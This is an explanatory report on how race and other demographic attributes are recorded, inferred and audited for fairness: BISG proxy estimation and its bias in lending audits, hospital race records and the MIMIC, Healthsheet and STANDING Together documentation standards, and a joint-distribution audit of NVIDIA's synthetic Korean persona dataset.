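When race is missing, American analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It uses the US Census Bureau's list of how many people with each common surname belong to each racial group, and census counts of who lives where. Surname and address together are the proxy. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

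P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area where the person lives. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group nationwide who live in that area. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Take an invented surname and neighborhood, in a country of 300 million people.

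| | Black | White | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| People in the country | 40 million | 200 million | 60 million |
| People in the neighborhood | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Neighborhood's share of the group, per million | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Surname share × neighborhood share | 22.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated probability | 85% | 11% | 4% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the products, 26.5. The result for Black is 85%, although only 30% of people with the surname and 65% of the neighborhood are Black. Because only 13% of the country is Black, the surname is more than twice as common among Black people as in the population as a whole, so it raises the probability above the neighborhood's 65%.

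If the surname isn't on the census list, the usual practice is to substitute each group's share of the whole population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains that the surname then cancels out of the formula. Everyone in this neighborhood with an unlisted surname therefore gets the same 65%. The paper instead uses a language-processing technique to estimate the missing surname probabilities.

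BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false whenever relatives with the same surname live near one another. The method also needs tables that few countries have, so analysts mostly use it in the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that replaces the surname table with lists of names associated with each group. But somebody still has to choose the groups, and the necessary counts by area exist only for a few broad racial categories.

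*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial partly because studies suggested that BISG exaggerates racial gaps.

### The effect of random errors

Errors unrelated to the outcome would make a gap look smaller, not larger. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a lender approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B. A proxy gives a share e of each group the other group's label, and these people are no more or less likely to get a loan than others in their group. A share 1 − e of the people labelled A then really belong to A, and the rest belong to B. The measured approval rates are:

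Labelled A: (1 − e)a + eb

Labelled B: (1 − e)b + ea

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2e)(a − b), so the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true one. If the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and e is 0.2, the measured rates are 66% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. An analyst who knew e could recover the true gap by dividing 12 by 0.6. At e = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips and the measured gap is zero.

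The measured gap can shrink more when one group is small. Suppose there are 900 people in A and 100 in B, and the proxy is right about 95% of each group. It labels 45 members of A and 95 members of B as B, so almost a third of the people labelled B belong to A. The measured gap is 13.5 points, compared with 18 if the groups were equal in size and the error rate were the same. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression, the statistical method usual in fair-lending tests. Each estimated group effect becomes a mixture of the true ones, and the differences tend to shrink toward the majority group even when most labels are right.

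### Errors related to the outcome

BISG's errors are systematic. *STRATA* (2025) cites a finding that the method correctly classifies 85% of Florida voters but often classifies minority residents of wealthy neighborhoods as white. These residents are also the people most likely to get a loan.

Chen and colleagues use two small examples to show how inferring people's group from where they live can distort the measured gap between groups. A rich neighborhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. An analyst who knows only where people live labels everyone in the rich neighborhood A and everyone in the poor one B, which is wrong for 30% of each group. If the errors were random, the measured gap would be 0.4 times the true one.

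The first and third rows below are their examples. The second is a variation in which the errors are unrelated to approval. The last column uses a different estimation method.

| Lending policy | True gap, A minus B | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve 80% of A and 40% of B in both neighborhoods | 40 points | 16 points | 6 points |
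| Favor B by 10 points within each neighborhood, but approve far more people in the rich one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Under the first policy, the lender approves only 30 members of B, all in the rich neighborhood, and the analyst has labelled them all A. The analyst has also labelled every rejected member of A as B. Every case that would have narrowed the estimated gap is therefore counted in the wrong group. Under the second policy, where people live doesn't affect their chances of getting a loan, and the random-error formula gives exactly the right answer. The error rate is 30% in both cases, so an analyst who knew only that rate could not tell whether to shrink the estimate or enlarge it.

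Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly instead of turning them into labels, so each person in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The estimate is exact under the first policy because the lender treats neighbors of different races alike. They prove that, in a large sample, its error depends only on how approval differs between groups among people with the same proxy values, which here means people in the same neighborhood. The method is therefore least accurate at measuring the plainest kind of discrimination, in which the lender prefers A to B among neighbors. In the second row, it estimates a 40-point gap as 6 points.

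Chen and colleagues took about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which race was known, and estimated race from location alone because the public files have no surnames. Assigning race labels from these estimates exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using the probabilities directly understated them. Requiring a probability above 0.9 instead of 0.5 to assign a label increased the bias and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold produced less bias only because two opposite errors partly canceled out, so there is no reason to expect it to produce less bias in other data.

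More recently, Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They found that the proxy's errors varied with a ZIP code's racial makeup and wealth and were still related to price after statistical adjustments, so here too the estimated gap could be too small or too large. They also cite earlier work showing that a proxy alone generally gives only a range for the gap, much as the shared code in German Credit does for men and women.

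### What a datasheet would have to report

"Inferred with BISG, 85% accurate" would be a good answer to question 21, but too little for a reader to correct a measured gap. A reader would need the following:

- The method and its inputs, including the year of the census tables, the size of the areas and the share of surnames with no match.
- Each person's probabilities, or at least the threshold for assigning a label and the number of people left without one among both approved and rejected applicants.
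- A sample of people who reported their own race, with counts for every combination of reported race, estimated race and loan decision.
- How the creators chose that sample, and how many people refused to answer.

The third item is the most useful. Under the first lending policy above, such a sample would show that 30% of the approved people labelled A belong to B, and that 30% of the rejected people labelled B belong to A. Correcting for those errors gives approval rates of 70% and 30%, and the true gap of 40 points. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough for this correction, because it doesn't separate approved people from rejected ones.

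A lender has to ask some people their race to know how well it can guess the race of the others. Regulation B allows this for a self-test if the lender tells applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer. But the people who answer may differ from those who refuse. If applicants who expect discrimination refuse more often, the sample will underrepresent the people who matter most to the test.

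### What practitioners can get

Outside lending, companies often lack data on race even where no rule forbids asking. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people, at 26 organizations, whose work involved bias testing or the rules on demographic data. Thirty-four worked at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. The researchers found them through their own contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn and referrals, so the sample probably leans toward companies that already cared about fairness, and race data may be even scarcer at other companies.

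Almost all of the interviewees described access to demographic data as a major barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Few had data on race, except in employment, health care and sometimes finance, so most didn't try to test for racial bias. One product manager said that people ask "Where's race?" at every assessment.

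European privacy law was an obstacle even for companies based in America. It gives special protection to data on race, but not to gender or age. Few practitioners thought it ruled out collecting race entirely, but many said that their companies preferred to avoid the risk. The principle of collecting no more data than necessary also worked against them, because they had to show that a fairness test was necessary before they knew whether it would find anything. (The EU has since permitted some processing of sensitive data to detect bias.)

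Companies were also reluctant to infer race, partly because customers have a legal right to see data about themselves. It was unclear whether this right covers a company's guesses, so a company that estimated its customers' race might have to show them the result. Outside auditors and firms that sell software to other businesses had even less access to sensitive data, although clients often ask them about bias.

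Data on sensitive attributes may be unreliable even when it is collected. The practitioners asked how to define the relevant social categories and how to make consent meaningful, and both affect what people answer. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* that fear can lead people to disguise their answers in surveys. Fear might also have affected the pronouns people gave in FHIBE.

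### Whether to collect it

Andrus and colleagues don't conclude that companies should simply collect more demographic data. There is a strong case against doing so, partly because someone who wanted to discriminate would need data on who is Black or Muslim. A company that collects this data for a fairness test and keeps its promises may still go bankrupt, get a new owner, lose the data to hackers or receive a government order to hand it over. The harm from a leak can last, because customers can't change their ancestry as they would a stolen password. The people who would benefit most from a fairness test often also have the most to fear from misuse of the data.

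Racial categories can also do harm. People who don't fit the categories on a form have to choose a wrong answer or none, and people whose race a company has guessed usually never learn of the guess, so they can't correct it. If these errors hide a gap in how a group is treated, the company will have a figure that wrongly suggests it treats the group fairly, which is worse for the group than having no figure.

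The groups concerned rarely decide whether to take part, what the categories are or what happens after a test finds a gap. A person who needs a loan isn't in a good position to refuse a lender's question, even if the form says answering is voluntary. The company can also measure a gap and do nothing about it. Andrus and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether fairness techniques do enough against discrimination to justify collecting such data.

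Leaving race out of the records doesn't stop discrimination, because a lender still has names and addresses, and a model can treat people differently by neighborhood without anyone intending it. Rouzer cites evidence that in 2023 applicants of color were denied mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Rouzer's organization represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits, but the kind of evidence matters more than the exact figures. Analysts can study mortgages this way because mortgage lenders must record race. For car loans, analysts have to guess it, and a lender accused of discrimination can then dispute the guess.

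The danger of a list is a strong objection to storing race next to every customer's name indefinitely, but a much weaker one to asking a sample of volunteers, having an outside auditor keep the answers, and deleting them after the test. The risk of misclassification is a reason to ask people their race rather than guess it, though it doesn't justify a form with bad categories. Limiting storage and asking people directly still don't give the groups a say. To give them one, a company would have to involve them before choosing the categories and commit to acting on the result.

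This last point seems decisive, because people who disclose their race take a risk in return for the chance that somebody will correct an unfair gap. A small, voluntary and temporary collection seems worth that risk when a regulator or court can force a correction. People gain nothing by disclosing when nobody will act on the result, a situation the CFPB's 2026 rule has made more common.

### Methods that need no demographic data

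Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training models to be fair without sensitive attributes. One family of methods, distributionally robust optimization, focuses on the people the model serves worst, regardless of their group. Wu and colleagues trace its use for fairness without group labels to a 2018 paper by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues.

In a simple version of this method, the analyst picks a share α of the population, such as 20%. The loss measures how wrong the model is about a person. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over everybody, while this method minimizes the average over the 20% of people with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least 20% of the population can have a higher average loss than those people. Lowering their average therefore lowers the highest average loss possible for any group of that size or larger, including groups that nobody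 thought to name.

Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 borrowers, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The 200 borrowers with the highest losses include all 100 errors, so their average loss is 0.5, and no group of 200 or more can have an error rate above 50%. That limit is the same whether all 100 errors are among 200 Black borrowers or the model is wrong about 10% of every group. It doesn't protect a group of 50, since the model could be wrong about all of them.

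This method still relies on a fairness assumption about which groups count, because α sets the size of the smallest group it protects. It also relies on the assumption that a high loss is a sign of unfair treatment, but some people have high losses because their records contain mistakes or their behavior is hard to predict. People who suffer discrimination may also have low losses. If the outcome column records whether a loan officer approved each applicant, and the officers turned away creditworthy Black applicants, a model that reproduces those decisions will have a low loss on those applicants, and the method will not protect them.

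A 2020 method by Preethi Lahoti and colleagues gives extra weight in training to the kinds of people for whom the model performs poorly. According to Wu and colleagues, it relies on correlations between the other columns, the outcome and the unrecorded groups, so it assumes that the groups differ in ways the dataset does record. If Black and white borrowers looked the same in every other column, the method couldn't give one group more weight than the other. It should find racial groups more easily in a dataset with detailed addresses, much the same information that BISG uses. Unlike BISG, it doesn't label the groups it finds, so nobody can check whether they correspond to race.

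Wu and colleagues report that methods without group labels are often less effective than those that use them. Their own method uses labels but allows for errors in them. To test how much errors matter, they first flipped up to half of the group labels, such as gender, in training data from the Adult dataset and a collection of deepfakes (videos altered or made by AI). As the errors increased, existing fairness methods left larger gaps between groups in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a person with a high income, above a randomly chosen negative one.

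Their remedy requires an upper limit on how far the recorded groups differ from the true ones. They prove that if a model meets their fairness condition on the recorded groups and this limit is 0.1, it can miss the condition on the true groups by at most 0.1. Training can then allow for the worst case within the limit. The guarantee depends on the limit being accurate, and they estimate the limit with large pre-trained models that process images and text, so the method assumes that these models can estimate how many of the labels are wrong. This is difficult to check for deepfakes, because an AI-generated face has no self-reported race to compare with the label.

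## Hospital records: templates that ask how race was recorded

American hospitals, unlike car lenders, usually record race. Their records allow a test of the defense that datasheets reveal little about sensitive attributes only because they contain so few questions. Medical researchers have written longer lists of questions, including direct ones about who classified the patients and why they used those categories.

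### How race gets into the record

A clerk usually enters a patient's race at registration. The recommended practice is to ask the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child. But in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) report that staff at their hospital system, Children's Mercy Kansas City, sometimes assumed the answer because the question felt uncomfortable. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes places with looser rules, where clerks judged race by appearance or asked in their own way, and overused the category "other".

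Children's Mercy records race when a child first comes in, so a teenager's entry may date from infancy. If there is no answer, the entry is "unknown", whether the parents didn't know, weren't there or refused. As in mortgage records, one column can mix people's own answers with guesses by staff.

The form can confuse people. At Children's Mercy, the field called "Ethnicity" offers only Hispanic as an option, and "Nationality" means ethnic background, not citizenship. Staff didn't always ask about nationality, because the system doesn't require an answer.

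Categories also differ between hospitals. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) explains that American record systems start from a list by the standards body HL7, and each hospital can adapt that list. It cites a study in which 56 institutions used ten different schemes. Many categories didn't match, and race or ethnicity was often missing, particularly for Hispanic patients.

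### How often the record matches the patient's answer

Cowden and colleagues asked the caregivers of 561 children about each child's race and ethnicity, then looked up the hospital's entry. The two agreed for about three-quarters of the children (76.8% in the results section, 74.6% in the abstract). For each group reported by caregivers, the table gives the share of children whose hospital record listed the same group.

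| Child's identity, according to the caregiver | Only this identity | This identity and another |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Hispanic | 94.0% | 33.3% |
| White | 95.7% | 33.0% |

The hospital record was very accurate for children with one identity but poor for children with several. Caregivers reported 42 American Indian and Alaska Native children, all of whom also had another identity, but the hospital record listed only six.

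Part of the difference arises because the researchers asked whether caregivers would use any other words for the child's heritage, background or ancestry, which invites longer answers than a registration form does. The caregiver's answer is also open to dispute. Of 96 teenagers who described their own identity, 18 had a caregiver who gave a different answer, though sometimes the difference was only between "Mexican" and "Hispanic".

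A single accuracy figure would hide how many children the record misses. The record identified only a third of the children who are White and another race, yet it agreed with the survey 84.4% of the time on whether a child belonged to this group. Agreement was high because most children aren't in the group and the record correctly left them out.

*Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found a similar pattern among 206 children in an emergency department. The record was wrong for about 7% of Black children and 8% of White children who weren't Hispanic, and for all 17 multiracial children. It was also wrong for 23 of the 29 children whose race or ethnicity differed from their parent's, as one would expect if clerks had gone by the parent's appearance.

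Adults' records have errors too. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* surveyed 117 patients and found that the recorded race differed from the patient's answer for 13% and the recorded ethnicity for 6%. (Cowden and colleagues appear to misreport this study, because they give 117 as the number of multiracial patients with a wrong entry, but only about 7% of the 117 were multiracial.) In older veterans' data cited by *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, two sources agreed on race for more than 90% of Black and White patients but only 23% of Native Americans.

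A researcher without a survey might check whether a patient's recorded race stays the same between visits. *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* did this for people with at least two emergency visits and found conflicting entries for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children. These low figures are only weak evidence that the records are accurate, because a wrong entry copied from one visit to the next creates no conflict.

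### The official categories are changing

Many record systems still follow the federal government's 1997 minimum categories, which treat Hispanic ethnicity and race as separate questions. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced that standard with a notice in the Federal Register (OMB, 2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) lists the main changes: one combined question, a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and more detailed answers.

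One purpose of the Census Bureau's plan for improved data collection was to reduce the number of people who choose "some other race", according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. Hispanic and Middle Eastern people often chose it because none of the listed races suited them. MC-MED, a dataset of emergency visits, probably shows the same effect. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) reports that the dataset's race field puts 34% of patients under "Other", while a separate field records 28% as Hispanic. An error rate for "Other" in MC-MED may therefore be largely an error rate for Hispanic patients.

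The new standard may never come into full use. OMB (2025) confirmed that it was still in effect but gave agencies until March 2026 to submit plans for adopting it. OMB (2026) moved that date to March 2027. Agencies also have six months beyond the original 2029 deadline to change their data collection. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the Trump administration was reviewing the categories and might not use them. Talking Points Memo reports that the Census Bureau has dropped its plan for the new questions.

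If hospitals do switch, a Lebanese American recorded as White one year could be recorded as Middle Eastern the next. The error rate for White patients might then change even if the model and everyone's care stayed the same. The documentation for a dataset that covers both periods needs to give the date of the switch, which a list of categories doesn't include.

### What MIMIC's documentation states

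MIMIC is a widely used family of research datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current generation, which covers 364,627 patients seen between 2008 and 2022. The researchers chose not to clean the data so that it would reflect real hospital records.

The documentation describes race differently in different tables. For hospital admissions, MIMIC gives the source as the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer database and warns that demographic entries may change from stay to stay. It doesn't specify who reported them. The column is called "race", but the explanation below it still uses the older name, "ethnicity".

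For emergency visits, MIMIC's *The edstays table* describes race as self-reported, in 33 categories, with very small groups merged into larger ones. It describes gender as "administrative", meaning whatever is recorded in the hospital system. Someone who combines the two tables will have two race columns, only one of which has a stated origin.

The documentation for MIMIC-III, the previous generation, is more open about entries that change between admissions. It describes such a change as reasonable for marital status or religion but "less reasonable" for ethnicity. The warning is useful, though a person's view of their own ethnicity can change, and a new entry may be a correction.

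### Healthsheet

In *Healthsheet* (2022), Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues adapted the datasheet to medical data. They answered the original questions for three public datasets: MIMIC-III and two on multiple sclerosis, one from clinical trials and one from a phone app. They drafted new questions where they found gaps and discussed the draft with 21 experts, including seven clinicians and six researchers in machine learning for health. They then answered the finished questionnaire for the same datasets. They acknowledge that involving patients could improve the questionnaire.

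The experts complained most about unclear descriptions of data, subjective labels and missing information about who could take part in a study. One described having to ask data providers whether "sex" meant sex at birth or self-reported gender. All 21 said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them, but they were speaking to the people designing the form, so their answers may overstate how much they would use it.

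When a dataset identifies demographic groups, Healthsheet asks its creators for:

- the reasons for recording these categories
- who classified the patients, and the source of the classification
- whether patients know about this use of their data and agreed to it
- any proven biological link between the attribute and the outcome
- any way for patients to change an entry later
- the size of each group, and any difference in results between groups

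If a dataset has no such groups, Healthsheet asks whether a regulation prevented the creators from recording them. An answer would help users of the car-loan data.

In their answers for MIMIC-III, Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote that most of the demographic information "could not be easily found in official sources", and they gave only percentages. By race, the patients were 70.9% White, 9.4% Black, 3.3% Hispanic, 2.3% Asian and 14.0% "Other". Rostamzadeh and colleagues don't explain whether "Other", the second-largest group, includes patients whose race is unknown.

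This is still an improvement on the original datasheet, where the same percentages would have adequately answered question 17 and given readers no reason to suspect a gap. Healthsheet also asks for the source, so readers can see that the people filling it in looked for one and didn't find it.

However, the question about the source gives "self-report", "investigator observed" and "electronic health record" as examples of acceptable answers. A creator who copied race from hospital records could truthfully give the last answer, and the reader would still not know whether patients or clerks had chosen the categories.

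More questions also mean more chances to make mistakes. Rostamzadeh and colleagues answer the question of whether MIMIC-III leaves out any records by describing the patients in someone else's MIMIC-IV study of people coming off ventilators. A reader could wrongly conclude that MIMIC-III excludes everyone under 18. The researchers had no part in creating MIMIC-III, and they recommend that a dataset's owners check every answer.

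### STANDING Together

The most ambitious attempt to set a standard is STANDING Together, an international project that ran from 2021 to 2023. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Its co-authors include Rostamzadeh and Tom Pollard, one of MIMIC-IV's creators.

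The project used the Delphi method, in which participants vote on draft proposals, comment on them and vote again on revised versions. The first online round had 194 participants, the second 106 and the third 71. The organizers would drop a proposal only if at least 75% voted against it, and none met that threshold. A meeting of 26 people in Birmingham, England, applied a stricter test, requiring 70% support for each proposal. The group removed three proposals and added one.

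The consensus is narrower than it may sound. The voters were 194 people from 25 countries. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later article on the project, describes four rounds of voting involving more than 350 people from 58 countries, but those figures include people who contributed in other ways. Alderman and colleagues also acknowledge that tired participants may have accepted most proposals without much thought.

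The recommendations fill several gaps in the original datasheet. Creators should explain which groups they describe and how they categorized people, an explanation that none of the 57 original questions calls for. They should also name any groups they know to be missing and say why, explain any merging of categories, and provide the original entries where possible.

Dataset creators should report how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" and, if possible, why. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 100 die in each. Staff record race for every survivor, but many of the patients who die arrive unconscious, and staff never record race for 10 of them in group A and 40 in group B. An analyst who drops the unknowns will calculate a death rate of 90 in 990 (9.1%) for A and 60 in 960 (6.3%) for B. A model that correctly predicts 10% for both would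 appear to overestimate the risk, mainly for group B.

Six further recommendations cover known or suspected bias, including missing data, exclusion and labels. One example is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that overestimates blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Dataset creators should disclose such differences even when they are unsure how much they matter. Alderman and colleagues want a reflective statement on each point rather than a yes or no, and they regard an admitted limitation as a strength of a dataset.

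Recent papers that use MIMIC show that a dataset's users still do much of this work. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compiled figures on race for 4,579 patients with heart scans by linking the scans to hospital records. When a patient's entries conflicted, it used the most frequent one. This rule is sensible, but it favors whichever entry staff copied most often.

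*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reduced the 33 categories for emergency visits to five, using the first word of each entry and putting the smallest groups into "Other". It lists all 33 in a supplement, so readers can see what it merged. In these papers, two sets of researchers made up their own rules for one hospital's race data, but that can't establish how well health datasets comply in general.

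### Two sets of answers for one column

The race column for emergency visits in MIMIC-IV is a fairly favorable case because its documentation gives the source. The table gives answers to the general questions, then to the extended ones. The percentages come from the study that reduced the column to five groups, and the rest comes from MIMIC's pages on its tables.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| **Original datasheet** | |
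| Which groups does the dataset identify, and how large are they? | 33 racial categories. Reduced to five, they make up these shares of visits: White 58.5%, Black 22.4%, Hispanic 8.3%, Asian 4.5%, other 6.3% |
| Did someone observe, report or infer the data? | Patients reported it |
| **Healthsheet and STANDING Together** | |
| Why these categories? | Not stated |
| Who chose each patient's category? | The patient. What staff did if a patient couldn't answer is not stated |
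| Did anyone merge categories? | Yes, very small groups. Which ones is not stated |
| Why are some entries "unknown" or "other"? | Not stated |
| Can a patient's entry change? | In the admissions table, yes, between stays. Which entry to trust is not stated |
| Which groups are missing or badly recorded? | Not stated |

The first two answers would reassure most readers, because patients chose their own category and even the Asian group has about 17,000 visits, which seems enough for a fairness test. A reader might reasonably report an error rate for each of the five groups.

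With the extended answers, the same reader would know not to draw conclusions about very small groups, which may be hidden inside larger ones. The reader could run the test with and without patients whose entries conflict, and report unknown entries separately. Six of the answers are "not stated", which gives the reader little information but identifies specific questions to ask the hospital.

Some of those gaps have good reasons. Merging very small groups probably protects patients, because a neighbor might recognize the only Samoan in a particular age group. STANDING Together allows dataset creators to publish totals instead of individual entries when this risk exists, so they could still document how many people they merged.

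The answer "patients reported it" also needs checking, because it may describe the hospital's policy rather than what happened at the desk. Cowden and colleagues' experience shows that the two can differ. Both forms include a question about whether anyone verified reported data, but a creator can answer "no". A survey of a few hundred patients, like the one in Kansas City, would be more informative than any further question on the form.

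### What race stands for in a model

Even if every patient's recorded race were exactly what that patient would choose, a developer would still have to decide whether to include race in a model and what it is supposed to measure there.

Race in a hospital record could stand for ancestry. Alderman and colleagues give the example of sickle cell disease, whose gene is particularly common among Black people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa. Even here, race is a rough guide, and a blood test can detect the gene directly. They argue that many other links between race and disease are better explained by deprivation, discrimination and violence.

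Race could also stand for how staff treat a patient. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite research showing that medical staff often underestimate Black patients' pain. Perceived race may therefore be the better measure for a model trained on pain scores, as it may be for one trained on a landlord's decisions. In that case, a developer following a form that treats self-report as the best source would use the wrong column.

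Healthsheet asks about proven biological links, but a creator who answers that there are none hasn't ruled out a social explanation. STANDING Together does better by asking a model's developers, who know what the model is for, to report and justify any use of race, including indirect use through a variable such as insurance status. Their justification can still be wrong.

Access to care is perhaps the hardest case. Suppose Black patients in a hospital's records die more often because they wait longer for treatment, and the records don't include the wait. A model that uses race will predict a higher risk of death for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same symptoms. This prediction helps the Black patient if the hospital gives extra monitoring to high-risk patients, but it could keep that patient from getting an intensive-care bed if the hospital reserves scarce beds for those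 most likely to survive. Recording the wait would let the model use the actual cause, but the hospital would still have to decide who gets a bed.

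## Synthetic Korean personas: an assumption disclosed and then tested

Outsiders can rarely check a hospital's account of how it recorded race, because patients' own answers are private. Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset that the American chipmaker NVIDIA released on April 20, 2026, was easier to check. It contains records of one million fictional Korean adults, which can be compared with the detailed statistics South Korea publishes on its real adult population.

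A synthetic persona is a profile of an invented person. Each record here has columns such as sex, age, province, education and occupation, plus seven short descriptions written by a language model. Developers use personas like these to train and test AI systems. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) presents the software that generated these personas and describes one of their uses as "controlled test populations".

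NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026) lists official sources for the data and calls every persona "demographically accurate". The announcement doesn't mention any simplifying assumptions, but the dataset card does. (A dataset card is similar to a datasheet but shorter, and usually appears on the dataset's download page.) The card states that sex, income, education and field of study "influence occupation assignment independently and interaction effects are not modelled".

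This sentence led Joonhyung Bae, a researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, to compare the personas' occupations with official data. In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) found that the personas match official figures well on single attributes but not on some relations between attributes.

### Marginal and joint distributions

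A marginal distribution describes one attribute by itself, such as the share of women. A joint distribution describes combinations, such as the share of people who are both women and machine operators. A dataset can match every marginal distribution and still get the joint ones wrong.

In this invented example with 1,000 workers, the first number in each cell is the official count, and the number in brackets is the count in a synthetic dataset.

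| | Machine operators | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 (120) | 420 (480) | 600 (600) |
| Women | 20 (80) | 380 (320) | 400 (400) |
| Total | 200 (200) | 800 (800) | 1,000 (1,000) |

Women are 10% of machine operators in the official data but 40% in the synthetic data, the same as their share of all workers. The synthetic dataset has lost the relation between sex and occupation. Comparing only the totals would not reveal this, because they match perfectly.

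Cramér's V measures how strong such a relation is. The first step is to calculate the count expected in each cell if the two attributes were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of people. Then:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the attributes are unrelated and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible. In the example, the synthetic counts equal the expected counts, and each official count differs from its expected count by 60. So χ² is 93.75 and V is about 0.31 for the official data, while V is 0 for the synthetic data.

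Bae's audit divides one V by the other:

R = V in the personas / V in the reference data

It flags a relation if R is below 0.7. If the synthetic dataset above had 50 women among its machine operators, halfway between the two counts, its V would be about 0.15 and R would be 0.5.

### What the audit found

The share of women among the personas is within about 0.06 percentage points of the official figure, and age and province also match closely. The table shows the six relations that Bae tested.

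| Relation | V in personas | V in reference | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 | flagged |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 | flagged |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 | inconsistent with conscription |
| Sex, age and being in the labor force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 | passed, with large errors at some ages |
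| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 | passed (control) |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 | passed (control) |

The personas overrepresent women among machine operators (29.3%, compared with 9.7% in the official data) and managers (39.5%, compared with 18.8%). They underrepresent women among clerical workers (40.9%, compared with 52.8%). Women's share of professionals is nearly the same in both sources, at about half.

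The errors are larger for field of study. In a national survey of recent graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked as professionals, a group that includes teachers, compared with 40% of personas with such degrees. Some difference is expected, because the survey covers people less than two years after graduation, while the personas are aged 19 to 99. But the gap for education degrees grew when Bae restricted the personas to university graduates aged 23 to 26.

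South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. In the personas, the figure is 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and 1.7% for men aged 31 to 35. The comparison is rough, because the age bands differ and Bae had to build the reference from yearbook figures and the conscription rules. The dataset also reduces six kinds of military status to active or not. These limitations could not plausibly explain so large a gap, or why men in their early thirties are more likely to be on active duty in the personas than men of conscription age. NVIDIA's sentence about occupation doesn't mention military service, so finding this error took some knowledge of Korea.

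Bae chose the two controls in advance as relations the personas ought to reproduce. For example, first names popular with older Koreans belong to 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. The controls show that the audit doesn't flag everything, but they show little more, because NVIDIA may have sampled names and marital status directly from the same statistics.

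### How firm the verdict is

The 0.7 threshold is a rule of thumb, as Bae acknowledges. It isn't a test of statistical significance, and nobody has shown that harm begins there. This matters most for sex and occupation, where the result depends on how one sorts job titles.

The personas have 2,120 different job titles, but the official table has nine occupational groups. Bae first sorted the titles with automatic rules, which gave the ratio of 0.578. Bae then reviewed 757 titles by hand against the national classification of occupations. With these corrections, the ratio rose to 0.713 or 0.725, depending on how the audit treated unreviewed titles, and the relation passed.

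For example, the automatic rules and three language models all put building guards in services, but the national classification puts them with unskilled manual workers. This decision alone affects 28,754 records. Only one person did the review, and that person could see the automatic suggestions, so a second reviewer might get yet another ratio.

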